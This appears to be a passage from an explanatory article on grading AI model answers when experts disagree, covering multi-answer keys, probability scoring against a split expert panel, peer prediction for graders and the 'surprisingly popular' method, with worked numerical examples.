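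Developers often deal with disagreement by adjudication, in which a senior expert or a discussion decides the final grade. This works when the disagreement comes from an error or missing context, because the adjudicator can look up the fact or ask for the missing detail, such as the altitude. If two agronomists disagree about whether groundwater matters more than yield, the adjudicator can only add her own preference, which the developer will then record as the correct answer.

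A majority label has the same problem, and it also doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions. An expert picked at random will match the majority on about 60 of them. A model that matches the majority on 80 will seem more accurate than the experts, but it may only have learned which opinion is more common.

The developer can instead accept several answers, as Digital Green did when its experts recorded both organic and chemical methods. For the milk question, the answer key should pair 1.13 with division by income and 0.94 with division by feed energy, and the grader should reject either figure if it comes with the wrong method. The grader should also reject the average, 1.03. Averaging helps when agronomists make separate errors in estimating one nitrogen rate, but 1.03 is not the milk's footprint by either method.

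An answer key like this works only if experts can list the defensible answers and exclude the rest. Otherwise, a model could earn full marks for any view that somebody holds. A sensible rule is to include an answer only if at least one expert can still defend it after the first two checks, in which the group removes errors and fills in missing details.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Where the evidence is thin, a developer can keep the whole spread of opinion and score how well an answer reflects it. Suppose that a panel of forest experts considers whether the farm's credits represent at least half the tonnes they claim. Sixty per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no. A model answers with a probability p. The grader picks an expert at random and gives the model an error of (1 − p)² if that expert said yes, or p² if she said no. With q for the share who said yes, the expected error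 is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from the experts' disagreement, and no answer can reduce it. The second is zero only when the model states the experts' actual share. For a 60 to 40 split, stating 60 per cent gives

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24,

while stating certainty gives 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. The table also shows a question on which experts split 99 to 1.

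| Model's stated probability | Expected error, 60–40 split | Expected error, 99–1 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A model that always answers "50 per cent" scores almost as well as possible on the evenly divided question but badly on the nearly settled one. The test therefore needs both kinds of question so that the developer can distinguish this model from one whose answers reflect how much experts disagree.

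A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how experts are divided. If six of ten experts say yes, the share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent, so the developer shouldn't conclude much from the difference between a model that estimates 60 per cent and one that estimates 50. The choice of panel matters at least as much as its size, because ten people who sell credits would answer very differently from ten who campaign against them.

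One objection to this score is that it treats popularity as truth. Most experts can be wrong, and the score would then penalise a model for being right. Suppose the credits are nearly worthless and a model gives a 10 per cent chance that they represent at least half their tonnes. Its error is 0.1², or 0.01, when measured against the truth, but its expected error against the experts is 0.24 + 0.5², or 0.49, which is worse than the error for false certainty in the table.

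The score measures how accurately the model reports the experts' opinions. "About 60 per cent of the experts on this panel think so" can be correct even if those experts are mistaken, and a shopper who can't examine the forest may want to know it. The developer can separately ask the model for its own probability that the claim is true, and score that against the outcome if anyone ever learns it. For the nitrogen question, a strip trial can provide an outcome after the harvest, which should then replace the panel's opinion in grading.

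This reply works for reporting results, but the objection is stronger if developers use the score as a training reward. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the forest, so the score would reward a model only for repeating the panel's opinion, however good its reasons for disagreeing. Developers can partly fix this by showing the experts the model's argument and asking them again. If the model has found a mistake in a baseline, some of them should change their minds.

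### Rewarding honest graders without an answer key

Peer prediction scores graders by how their verdicts relate to other graders' verdicts, so it can be used when nobody knows the right answers. Simply rewarding agreement would encourage everyone to guess the popular answer, so one version subtracts the agreement between verdicts on different questions.

Suppose two lazy graders each pass 90 per cent of answers at random. Their verdicts on the same answer match 82 per cent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their verdicts on different answers also match 82 per cent of the time. Graders earn the difference between these two rates, so these two earn nothing. Two graders who read the answers, each pass half of them and agree on 85 per cent would match only about half the time on different answers, so they would earn 0.85 − 0.50, or 0.35. The calculation resembles the one for kappa, but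 here the result determines the graders' pay.

This discourages careless grading but, like the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, it also rewards graders who consistently track something irrelevant, such as length.

A related method looks for cases where the majority is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

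Suppose specialists are asked whether a canning recipe can just say "bottled lemon juice". Seventy per cent accept this wording, and the other 30 per cent reject it because they have read the newer guidance on juice not made from concentrate. Those who accept it have never heard of the problem and predict that 95 per cent of their colleagues will agree. Those who reject it know that many colleagues haven't read the guidance, so they predict that 70 per cent will accept the wording. The average prediction is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70, or 87.5 per cent acceptance. Only 70 per cent accept it, so rejection is more popular than predicted and is therefore the method's answer.

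The method works here because the better-informed minority understands what the majority believes and why. It would be much less useful for deciding whether yield matters more than clean groundwater. One answer might still be more popular than people predicted, but this would show only that they had misjudged each other's priorities.

For such a question, the developer can grade how fairly an answer describes each position. An agronomist who prioritizes groundwater marks whether she would accept the model's account of her view as her own, and one who prioritizes yield does the same for his. Each also checks the facts in the other's section, such as how much nitrogen reaches the groundwater at each application rate, because an answer can describe both views fairly and still give the farmer a wrong number.
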